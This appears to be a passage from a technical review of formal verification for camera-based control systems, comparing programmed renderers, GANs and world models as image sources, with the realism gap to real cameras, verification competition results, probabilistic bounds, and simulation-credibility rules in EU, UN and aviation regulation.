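| Colour GAN, 10 decisions per second (Cai and colleagues) | 32 × 32, colour | 2, plus 4 latents within ±0.01 | About 3,600 machine-hours | 5,707 of 10,000 cells proved safe, 776 undecided |
| Colour world model, 20 decisions per second (Akinwande and colleagues) | 32 × 32, colour | 2, plus the sun's altitude | 550 GPU-hours | 4,677 of 10,000 cells proved safe, 1,825 undecided |

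The table can't be used to rank the sources, because the hardware, networks and properties differ between rows. An hour on a laptop is not comparable with an hour on an H100. The splat row covers the computation only as far as the pixels, the decoder row covers single images, and the last two rows cover a car's motion until it stops. Even those two differ in verifier, controller and decision rate.

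### Results on equal hardware

The verification competition compares tools more fairly because its organisers run them on equally priced machines with the same time limits. Four of its problem sets involve image sources.

The GAN set connects a generator, which produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. A verification tool must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain attention layers.

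In the distribution-shift set, a generator slants a handwritten digit in ways it learned from data, and a classifier must still label the digit correctly. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of one fixed image, so only the eight latents vary. In the taxiing set, the verifier checks whether the joined generator and controller satisfy the linear formulas of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues.

Only one condition varies in MetaRoom, the indoor camera set. But the set consists of separate pixel ranges, so the tools receive 5,376 inputs and no record of the movement that links them.

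The results for 2025 come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Problem set | Inputs to the verifier | Settled by the leading tools, 2025 | Settled by the leading tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with distance estimator | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Learned distribution shift | 792, mostly fixed | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
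| Taxiing generator and controller | 4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Camera movement in a room | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

"Settled" includes counterexamples, which made up 12 of the 20 results on the GAN set in 2026. For the room in 2025, another tool, PyRAT, reported answers to all 100 problems, but two of them counted as wrong under an alternative scoring rule that allowed small rounding errors.

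Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, give an idea of how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation, without branch and bound. In 2026 it settled 61 of the 72 distribution-shift problems but only 15 of the 60 taxiing problems. Eight tools with more thorough methods settled all 60 taxiing problems. These have only four inputs, so splitting the input range takes little compute.

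Building a verifier has also become easier. Two people at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It came second overall in 2026, matched the winner on all four of these sets, and had no incorrect results in the main track. If a verifier lacks a rule for a renderer operation, adding one is probably easier now than when most of these studies began.

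The near-perfect scores apply to small pieces of a task. Each GAN problem covers only narrow ranges of distance and latents, and each room problem covers a tiny camera movement. The time limit for a GAN problem averages 17 minutes, so one machine would need about four months if every cell of the 10,000-cell braking grid took that long.

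## How far the generated images are from real ones

A proof covers only the images that the source can make, and these can differ from the camera's images in two ways.

Suppose a network takes a single pixel as input. In some state, the real camera gives that pixel a brightness between 0.4 and 0.7, while the image source gives it 0.5 to 0.9. The input set then lacks brightnesses from 0.4 to 0.5, so if the network fails at 0.45, the proof can succeed and the aircraft can still leave the runway. The set also includes brightnesses from 0.7 to 0.9, which the real camera doesn't produce in that state, so the proof fails even if the network fails only at 0.8.

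A proof over generated images does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce. The generator may also produce images that would never occur in reality, and these cause false alarms. False alarms take up engineers' time, but engineers can look at the failing image and judge whether it is realistic. Missing images are more dangerous because the verifier's output does not show which ones are missing.

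### How each kind of source goes wrong

A programmed renderer shows only what its programmers included. The road scene that Yang and Rinard used has no dirt on the lens, no glare and no sensor noise. Full simulators include more but still simplify. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists synthetic images and less dense laser-scanner data among the likely differences between a simulated drive and a real one, and warns that even small rendering details could change what the car perceives.

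Renderers also produce surplus images when engineers set the ranges of conditions too wide. The colour braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues cover scenes with the sun directly overhead, which never happens outside the tropics.

A learned generator misses anything absent from its training images, and it can also miss some of what they contain. When Katz and colleagues trained a small runway generator adversarially, it seemed to produce only views from between the painted dashes. A proof using that generator would not have covered views with a dash in the foreground. Learned generators also produce images with no real counterpart. These come from artefacts, which Katz and colleagues found near the ends of the latent range, and from noise that changes parts of the picture at random.

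In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such noise can widen a verifier's bounds. They ran one verifier on the same ten sets of starting states, once with a GAN that had two noise latents and once with a generator that had none. The verifier bounded the margin by which the system meets its requirement, and the bounds were 1.9 to 69 times as far apart with the GAN. For a pole that must not lean more than 12°, they were 0.963 radians (55°) apart with the GAN and 0.014 radians (0.8°) apart with the other generator. Surplus images probably don't explain the whole difference, because two extra inputs also loosen the verifier's approximations.

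### Recall

Katz and colleagues proposed a way to measure what is missing. For an image *o* of state *s*, they compute the distance to the nearest image that the generator *G* can make of that state:

d(o) = min ‖o − G(z, s)‖, over all permitted latents z.

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A neural network verifier solves the minimisation, so the result covers the whole latent range rather than a sample of it. *Recall* is the share of images for which d(o) is at most a chosen limit, r_max.

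A distance of 1 can come from changing one pixel from black to white, or from changing each of the 128 pixels in a taxiing image by 0.088, which is about 23 levels in an 8-bit image.

The distilled generator scored clearly better than the collapsed one. Its worst match was for a state near the limit of the training range, and showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The collapsed generator's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash. Katz and colleagues also used recall to check their decision to narrow the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8. Recall fell only slightly, so little of the variety in the training images was lost by removing the artefacts.

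Akinwande and colleagues found a root mean square error of 0.041 per pixel for the distilled generator, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.46 per image. They set the latents to zero instead of searching for the best match, so the nearest generated image is often closer to the real one than that.

### What a high recall leaves open

Katz and colleagues computed recall on the 10,000 images they had used for training. All the images came from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. A high score therefore shows that the generator has learned this stretch under these conditions. Recall doesn't fall if the generator can't produce the runway crossing where the network veered off in the VerifAI tests, because none of the images show it.

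Testing on images held out of training solves only part of this problem. Akinwande and colleagues held out 1,002 of the 10,000 images when they trained their own models. This guards against a generator that has memorised its examples, but the held-out images show the same 200 m as the training images.

Pixel distance also gives every pixel equal weight, but a controller's output may depend strongly on a few of them. Geng and colleagues found a clear example when the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. They trained one generator on pixel error alone and others with an added penalty for generated images that changed the controller's commands.

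| Training of the generator | Mean squared pixel error | Error in the controller's command | Drift from the true path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| With a moderate penalty on command errors | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |
| With a penalty 1,000 times as heavy | 0.0143 | 0.013 | 0.06% |

The drift is a percentage of each state variable's range. The generator with the lowest pixel error drifted by far the most, and the one with the highest pixel error followed the true path best. The latter is not necessarily the best choice because, as Geng and colleagues point out, it fits the controller rather than the camera.

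An engineer should compare the controller's behaviour as well as the images. Katz and colleagues compared both. The network's estimates of position and heading had similar errors on true and generated images, and simulated runs from nine starting positions looked alike with either kind of image. These tests covered only a sample of states, so they support the generator but prove nothing about the states in between.

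### From nearby images to a guarantee

A real image can fall outside the input set even when recall is perfect. If an image lies 0.3 away from the nearest generated one, the proof doesn't cover it, and the network may fail on it. The taxiing proof covered only the generated images, because Katz and colleagues left additional pixel noise to future work.

The repair is to enlarge the input set. For each state *s*, let B(s) contain every image within distance *r* of some image g(s, z). The verifier then analyses

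f(g(s, z) + e), for every pixel change e with ‖e‖ ≤ r.

If the closed-loop proof still succeeds, the system is safe on any run in which every camera frame lies in the enlarged set for its state.

Some real frames may still fall outside. Suppose that at each step this happens with probability at most ε. A run of *T* frames can be unsafe only if at least one frame escapes, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

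P(unsafe) ≤ P(frame 1 escapes) + … + P(frame T escapes) ≤ Tε.

In the version of the taxiing task that Akinwande and colleagues describe, a run lasts 16 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, so T = 320. If ε = 0.0001 and the controller reads a new image at every step, the probability of an escape is at most 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032, or 3.2%. But the controller in that task updates its steering only once a second, so only 16 frames matter and the limit falls to 0.16%.

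The inequality holds even if the frames are dependent, as they are in practice, because dirt on the lens in one frame is still there in the next. If frames fell outside the set independently, the probability that at least one of 320 did so would be 3.15%, almost the same as the limit. If every frame fell outside the set in one run out of 10,000, and none did in the other runs, the probability would be 0.01%.

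To use the inequality, an engineer must measure ε on real frames from the conditions of use, in states that the controller reaches. The rule for tests without failures, ln(1/δ)/n, gives the number of frames needed. To show with 99.9% confidence that ε is at most 0.0001, about 69,100 independent frames must all lie within *r*. Neighbouring frames from the same run aren't independent, so this would take a great many runs.

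Counting whole runs requires far fewer samples. If 216 independent runs contain no frame outside the enlarged set, the same rule shows with 99.9% confidence that at most 3.2% of runs contain an escape. The factor T drops out because the engineer directly measures whether each run contains an escape.

A larger *r* leaves fewer frames outside the input set but makes the proof harder. For example, if the steering angle can change by at most 4° per unit of image distance, an *r* of 0.5 widens the range of steering angles in every cell by 2° in each direction. At 5 m/s, this lets the heading drift by an extra 2° per second.

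Covering glare would require a much larger *r*. Glare might brighten ten of the 128 pixels by 0.5. The taxiing task's preprocessing, which shifts each image to an average brightness of 0.5, would then darken every pixel by 0.039. The resulting image would be about 1.5 away from the original, more than three times the typical distance of 0.46. An *r* of 1.5 would also allow two pixels to change from white to black, which may be enough to erase part of a line. For large, structured changes like glare, it makes more sense to add the change to the image source than to increase *r*.

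The value of *r* should also come from data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues similarly that proofs based on a manually chosen noise bound give no formal guarantee about the system without evidence for the bound. It combines conformal prediction with an analysis of the states the system can reach.

### Distance to a simulator

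The recall and error figures for the main taxiing and braking generators measure distance from X-Plane or CARLA frames, not from photographs. In their fidelity results, Geng and colleagues use "real camera" to mean CARLA frames and the simple drawings of the OpenAI Gym tasks.

The simulator's own errors add to this distance. Suppose a photograph from the wing of the Cessna lies within distance *a* of X-Plane's frame for the same state, and that frame lies within *r* of a generated image. The photograph can then be as far as *a* + *r* from the generated image, and a proof about the real aircraft must allow for that distance. Recall on simulator frames measures only *r*. If *r* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, improving the generator enough to halve *r* reduces the total only from 2.4 to 2.2.

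Measuring *a* requires photographs taken at known positions and headings, under known conditions. Preprocessing makes the comparison somewhat easier. In the taxiing task, shrinking the frame to 8 × 16 pixels averages out fine texture, and setting every frame to the same average brightness removes differences in overall exposure, but neither step removes a shadow in the wrong place.

Modelling the network's outputs instead of its images can still leave a gap between simulation and reality. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build a statistical model of how often an object detector sees an obstacle at each distance. They show that, with high probability, the model doesn't overstate the safety of the braking system that supplied the data. They also observe that many earlier perception models have not been proven conservative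 about physical reality. They tested a trained detector in the CARLA driving simulator, so the guarantee from that test covers only braking in the simulator.

### Game engines, splats and diffusion models

Newer image sources might bring simulated images closer to camera images. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a driving simulator based on Gaussian splats, compares the alternatives in general terms. Game engines are fast and interactive, but their hand-made materials and approximate physics often leave a noticeable gap from recorded scenes. Diffusion models make convincing photographs, but they work in two dimensions without a consistent 3D scene. They are also slow for a control loop, and successive frames may be inconsistent.

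For a closed-loop proof, the lack of a 3D scene is a serious fault even if every frame looks perfect. Each image given to the controller must show the obstacle at the distance that the equations of motion give. A photorealistic image that shows the obstacle two metres too close is one that the real camera would not produce in that state.

Splat scenes start from photographs and keep the geometry. *Real2Sim* (2026) fitted splats to two recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public driving dataset, and reports that the rendered views closely match the recorded frames. However, the frames it displays come from the same stretches it used for fitting. For one drive, it trained on frames 50 to 100 and shows frames 50 to 80 from the forward camera. This tests how well the scene reproduces the recorded drive. A controller under verification will steer to positions where the recording car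 never was, so the views from those positions need checking.

A useful test would be to reproduce one road with all three methods and compare the resulting images with photographs from camera positions that none of the methods had used. The comparison should cover the controller's commands as well as the pixels.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Another way to judge a simulator is to check whether its test results hold in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an experiment with a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped.

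A test counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs altogether.

| Verdict in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
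| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the top row ended in a collision with the dummy. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests, since randomly chosen ones would mostly have been safe. But with only eight runs, the true share of failures that carry over could be from about 24% to 91%.

Simulation and track tests agreed less closely on distances than on verdicts. In one test, the car came within 5.85 m of the pedestrian in simulation and within 1.94 m on the track. In another, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs.

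The researchers simulated four track runs again with the timings they had recorded, to separate the simulator's errors from mistakes in setting up the track. They measured the largest deviation between two paths, counting a metre or a second as one unit. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The researchers conclude that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

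Image realism explains little of this, because Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner, not a camera. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and the collision to a failure to detect the pedestrian. The experiment is good evidence that whole scenarios can transfer, but it doesn't test whether a vision network's failures on rendered images recur on photographs.

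Such evidence takes a lot of work to collect. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Failures on images that aren't valid tests

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied false alarms directly. They ran five tools on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ordinary objects to generate images that would make a classifier fail. They then asked 220 people what the images showed, with two people per image, and dropped the images on which the two disagreed.

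For the house numbers, every image started as a 5, and the classifier had labelled every final image as something else.

| Tool | How it changes the image | Recognisable as a house number | Of those, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Alters pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Alters pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Moves the latents of a learned generator | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters features inside a learned generator | 81% | 46% |
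| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit from a programmed outline | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but in about nine out of ten the digit had changed. In one, people saw a 1 instead of the original 5, so a classifier that no longer answered 5 was not wrong. Verification has the same problem when a latent variable moves the runway in the image, because the correct output changes too.

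These results don't show that learned generators are generally worse. On photographs of a pizza, all the images from Feature Perturbations were recognisable and kept their label. DeepJanus, which uses a drawing program written by people, did well on handwritten digits but badly on house numbers, because it drew black-and-white outlines where the real pictures have colour and background. The tools also searched for failures, so the percentages describe images that a classifier gets wrong, not typical output. That makes them more relevant to verification, because a verifier also looks for the worst image in the set.

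Automatic checks missed some of the bad images. Riccio and Tonella used two checks based on autoencoders, which accept an image if the autoencoder can rebuild it accurately. The checks accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. They accepted every pizza image from Sinvad, while people accepted only 60%. An autoencoder trained on a large, varied collection learns to rebuild almost any picture, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an image is realistic. Toledo and colleagues used a similar reconstruction score to judge their clothing counterexamples.

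### Checking a model in a new environment

A source that matches one environment may not match the next. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a statistical check for this. They leave the images out and model only the errors in the estimates that the network derives from them:

1. They divide the states into cells and record how often each estimate occurs in each cell.
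2. They replace each frequency with an interval that allows for the limited data.
3. A verifier computes the lowest probability of success for any frequencies within these intervals.
4. In a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate how likely it is that the new frequencies also lie within the intervals.

Suppose a proof assumes that the probability of an estimate being one cell too far left is between 5% and 15%. If data from a new airport suggest that the true probability is almost certainly near 30%, the proof does not apply there.

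The check was tested on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In four environments that matched the original, the confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In each of ten environments with a shifted estimate, it was 0.00.

The ten shifted cases were easy to recognise. Even at the smallest shift, 2.45 units, the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to about 50%, and it only had to come within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether those environments should count as shifted, but these are the cases an engineer would most need help with. The reported confidence is also the median over all cells, so nearly half could fit worse. Both of their test systems are simulated, and this one has no camera.

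Interval width has the same effect here as the distance *r* for images. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit, but lower the probability of success that the verifier can guarantee.

Akinwande and colleagues cite Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, for the claim that failures found in world models also occur in the real world, but that paper's experiments don't test the claim. Ward and colleagues trained a world model on successful runs in which a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre. The model predicts what the gripper cameras will record next and how uncertain that prediction is, and high uncertainty raises an alarm.

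On average across 32 splits of the calibration data, the alarm caught 95% of real failures and stayed silent on 88% of normal runs. Both figures are rough because the test data contained only nine failures and seven normal runs. They are evidence that a learned model can detect when a real robot's situation differs from its training data, which is different from predicting failures in advance.

A monitor could also supplement a proof over generated images, much as Yang and Rinard suggested for their road scene. The aircraft could slow down or alert the pilot whenever a frame is further than *r* from every generated image. Ward and colleagues note that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may also trigger their alarm.

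## What each source asks people to trust

Measurements of the realism gap cover only collected frames. For all other images, a reviewer has to rely on what they can learn by inspecting the image source, and that differs greatly between programmed and learned sources.

### Reading a programmed renderer

A programmed renderer consists of equations, constants, scene contents and code, and a reviewer can test each separately. Photographs of a printed checkerboard give the camera's focal length, and a surveyor can measure the runway markings. The effect of a wrong constant is also easy to calculate. In a pinhole camera, the simplest geometric model, a marking's distance from the image centre is proportional to the focal length. If the real focal length is 2% longer than the one in the program, a marking drawn 100 pixels from the centre should be 102 pixels from it.

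Readers can also find mistakes from a paper alone. In their landing model, Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway line determine the aircraft's position and pitch, but they omit the proof. Their formulas show that this fails when the camera is directly in line with the runway line. Both ends then appear at the horizontal centre of the image, and their two vertical coordinates are not enough to determine height, distance and pitch.

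For a runway side line 3,000 m long, an aircraft 1,000 m short of it at a height of 100 m gets the same coordinates as one 500 m short at about 44 m, if their pitch differs by 0.7°. The safety argument depends on converting coordinates back to metres, so this ambiguity has to be removed, which can be done by adding the coordinates of the runway's other side line. Nobody could find or repair such a fault by reading a GAN's weights.

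Review is less effective at finding what a renderer leaves out. Someone reading the equation for the centreline has no reason to think of the aircraft's own shadow, which Fremont and colleagues suspected as a cause of errors only after test runs had gone wrong on clear afternoons. A better safeguard is to have pilots and airport staff list conditions without looking at the renderer, so that the reviewer can search the program for each one.

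Wrong assets are also hard to spot. If a simulator's stored model of the runway has outdated markings, every image of the runway will be wrong in the same way, even if the equations and code are correct. Only a comparison with the actual runway would reveal the error.

The formula that a verifier analyses can also differ from the code that runs. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's camera equations round each projected point down to a whole pixel, but their change of coordinates omits this step. Computers also round the numbers they store. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so a program using them can't distinguish 3.00000001 from 3. An error of that size barely changes the brightness of a grey image, but if pixels can only be 0 or 1, it can flip a pixel when a line runs along that pixel's edge. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly, but a reviewer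 has to check that it does.

### Reading a learned generator

A learned generator's nearest equivalent to a scene description is its training data. Katz and colleagues describe their training data in enough detail to review, and at one second per image, a reviewer could look at all 10,000 images in under three hours.

A generator may not reproduce all the variety in its training data, so a reviewer also needs coverage tests, such as recall. The reviewer can also vary one input at a time to see whether it moves the runway or only changes its brightness. Testing every combination of 21 values for each of two latents takes 441 images per state, and an input's effect may differ between states.

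A reviewer can search a scene program for the word "fog". The distilled taxiing generator has 232,000 unlabeled parameters, and none of these checks explicitly lists fog as included. The generator might produce fog at some positions but not others, or combine it with another condition in the same latent variable.

Named inputs make a generator easier to read, but they may cover fewer conditions than a claim of safety suggests. Akinwande and colleagues formally define a safe system as one that behaves correctly under every condition in a set Ξ, which for the braking task covers lighting and weather. To make the problem manageable for a verifier, they replace Ξ with the range of the latents, which in the colour task covers only the sun's altitude. A reader who sees "safe under all conditions" therefore has to check which set the proof used.

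Reviewers also depend on what developers publish. The training data for the braking GANs was never published, and Akinwande and colleagues had to take the car's two deceleration constants from a layer of the released model.

### Geometry or data

Because of this difference, Santa Cruz and Shoukry recommend designing controllers from data and verifying them with physical models. Geometric camera models existed long before deep learning, but researchers found it hard to build high-performance vision systems from them. Verifying a controller is an easier use of these models because they only have to predict images, not interpret them. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that other abstractions of perception have only passed tests on samples and carry no formal guarantee.

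A year earlier, Katz and colleagues had made the opposite objection to the methods of Sun and colleagues and of Yang and Rinard. Those methods need an exact geometric mapping from the state to the controller's input, which Katz and colleagues say often doesn't exist in complicated real-world scenes.

The objection about samples also applies to geometric models, because people can check whether the camera on the wing matches the equations only by taking measurements at a limited number of positions.

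The same number of samples supports a geometric model more strongly than a learned generator. Projection follows the same law everywhere, and only a few constants have to be estimated. Once a handful of photographs have set those constants, every further photograph tests the model. If the model predicts the markings correctly at 2 m and 8 m from the centreline, there is good reason to expect the same at 5 m. The original taxiing GAN has 2.76 million parameters, but its training set contains only 1.28 million pixel values, so a close fit to those values is much weaker evidence about the positions in between.

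The objection about exact mappings is also only partly right. X-Plane drew all the images in the taxiing task, so a programmed mapping from state to image existed, but no verifier could analyse it. The objection is much stronger for photographs of a real runway, since nobody can write down where every skid mark lies and how it reflects light at each hour.

However, a proof needs only a set of images that contains the real ones, not an exact mapping. An engineer could take the position of the painted lines from geometry and let the brightness of the paint vary between 0.5 and 0.9 and that of the asphalt between 0.2 and 0.4. This would cover some fading and changes of light without a model of either. The drawback is that the set would also contain unrealistic images. If every patch of asphalt can vary independently, the set includes an image where a row of lighter patches looks like a faint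 second centreline, and the network may fail on it. A learned generator would probably leave that image out, because nothing like it occurs in the training data.

The best approach is probably to set objects' positions with geometry and take their appearance from data. An object in the wrong place changes the correct answer, while a wrong shade of grey usually doesn't. Splat scenes already partly work this way.

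Santa Cruz and colleagues state the conditions of their geometric method in advance. Their guarantee for estimating a camera's pose requires a calibrated camera and a flat object of known shape that stays fully in view. Any two poses that produce the same image must also be close together, and no more than a set number of pixels may be wrong. An engineer can check the calibration and the object's shape before use. Counting the wrong pixels is harder because it requires the ideal image from the camera's true pose, which is what the system is trying to estimate. An engineer can count them in a laboratory that tracks the camera, but not on the road.

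### What a taxiing result would rest on

Some assumptions in the taxiing task don't depend on the image source. The aircraft is assumed to roll at exactly 5 m/s and turn exactly as the formula predicts. The version that Akinwande and colleagues write out sets the disturbance to zero, which excludes crosswinds and slipping tyres. The preprocessing and the network on the aircraft must also match those in the analysis.

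The remaining assumptions concern the images. The geometric model here is a hypothetical extension of Yang and Rinard's flat road, with painted dashes added.

| Image source | What people must believe | A check that could prove them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric model | The runway is flat and its markings match the drawing. The focal length and camera position are right. Shadows, skid marks and the crossing runway stay within the permitted brightness ranges. | Survey the markings, calibrate the camera, and look for real frames with pixels outside their computed ranges. |
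| Sampled simulator | X-Plane draws the conditions in its settings, and its frames resemble real ones. The probabilities in the scene program match actual operations. | Compare frames with photographs, and the program's hours and weather with the airport's records. |
| GAN | A 200 m stretch represents the whole runway. The small copy kept the variety of the large GAN. Latents between −0.8 and 0.8 produce every appearance that matters. | Measure recall on new frames from other stretches, hours and weather. |
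| World model with named inputs | The named inputs account for everything that changes the image at a given state. Each input has the effect that its name implies. | Look for two real frames with the same state and inputs that still differ. Compare generated frames with new ones at chosen input values. |

The sampled simulator requires no trust in a verifier, but it gives a limit on the failure rate instead of a proof. The other three sources also require trust that the verifier's software is correct.

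Akinwande and colleagues compared their taxiing world models with X-Plane frames but didn't verify the controller through them. A version with named inputs would first need the distance along the runway, to place the dashes. If this distance entered the network the way the sun's altitude does in the braking task, a dash would fade out while another faded in, instead of moving past. The distance would therefore have to enter with position and heading. Dividing each of these three quantities into 128 parts would increase the grid from 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million.

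### Changing the input set after seeing the result

Katz and colleagues cut the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 only after analysing their first verification results. They report this openly, but narrowing the range at that stage carries a risk.

Suppose an engineer divides the range of a latent variable into ten parts, and the network fails in two of them. If the engineer removes those two parts, the proof succeeds. That proof is correct for the images that remain, but the same procedure would produce a proof for any network that passes in at least one part, so success is little evidence that the network is good.

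Removing images is legitimate if the camera could never take them, but whoever judges that should not know how the network performed. People who haven't seen the verification results could be asked to pick out the artefacts from a mix of real frames and images generated at the ends of the range. Alternatively, the range could be chosen before the first run, using recall on frames that were not used in training, unlike those in the taxiing study. Publishing results with and without the cut would also show readers how much of the proof depends on it.

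Engineers can narrow a programmed range for the same bad reason, but a reviewer can see what they removed. If failures at the runway crossing led someone to change the starting distance from 0–2,000 m to 0–1,300 m, the new numbers would appear in the scene program. The airline could also instruct pilots not to use the system beyond 1,300 m. It could do the same with a limit on another named input, such as the sun's altitude, but pilots couldn't follow an instruction to avoid latent values above 0.8.

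### What regulators require of simulation evidence

Regulators of automated vehicles face similar questions when a manufacturer submits simulated tests. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated driving systems, and the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. The manufacturer must produce a "simulation handbook" with evidence on these points, among others:

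- the modelling assumptions and the limits they place on the simulation
- the data used to validate the model, and the procedures for fitting its parameters
- tests for faults in the code, and estimates of numerical errors such as rounding
- a search through the input ranges for combinations that give unstable or unrealistic results
- comparisons with the real world, and a reason why the remaining difference is acceptable
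- the uncertainty in the results, with safety margins to match.

The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation used for certification and be able to trace results back to the version that produced them.

Most of these requirements fit a learned generator, although they don't mention neural networks. Training fits parameters to data, so the manufacturer would have to document it. A planned search for unrealistic results could have found the artefacts in the taxiing GAN before any verification run. Random models must be exactly repeatable, and a GAN is if the engineer stores the latents. The framework also suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty from a model's structure. Engineers could check a geometric camera model and a learned generator against each other in this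 way.

Two of the provisions are harder to meet with a learned generator. One suggests comparing the code with exact solutions where possible, which exist for a pinhole camera but not for a GAN. The other requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way outside them. For the taxiing GAN, this would mean showing that 200 m of runway are representative of the rest.

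The credibility framework covers virtual testing and sets no separate conditions for proofs by a neural network verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the framework unchanged.

UN News (2026) reports that two newer United Nations rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, says in its blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027. It also quotes a provision under which assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests.

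In a meeting report in *ADS* (2026), an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. There may therefore be no fixed test of image quality, and a manufacturer that used a learned generator would probably have to justify it in the safety case. A June 2026 proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

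In October 2026, the drafting group discussed a second phase of the rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper on credibility and testing, and a Japanese paper on driving systems that consist of a single AI model. It also summarises a Dutch proposal, from a separate meeting on AI, for auditing how companies manage the AI they develop. None of the three summaries mentions learned image generators. The Dutch proposal might apply to them indirectly, because it covers training data, model development and the control of later changes.

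According to an earlier proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features for vehicles. They may have the same difficulty auditing an AI model that generates test images.

A taxiing aircraft would come under aviation rules instead. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is basing its AI rules on an earlier concept paper about machine learning. Its plan has three parts: a framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, general guidance on how to comply, and adaptations for individual fields of aviation. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Requirements for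 a taxiing camera, and for the simulated images that test it, would fit best in the adaptations for individual fields.
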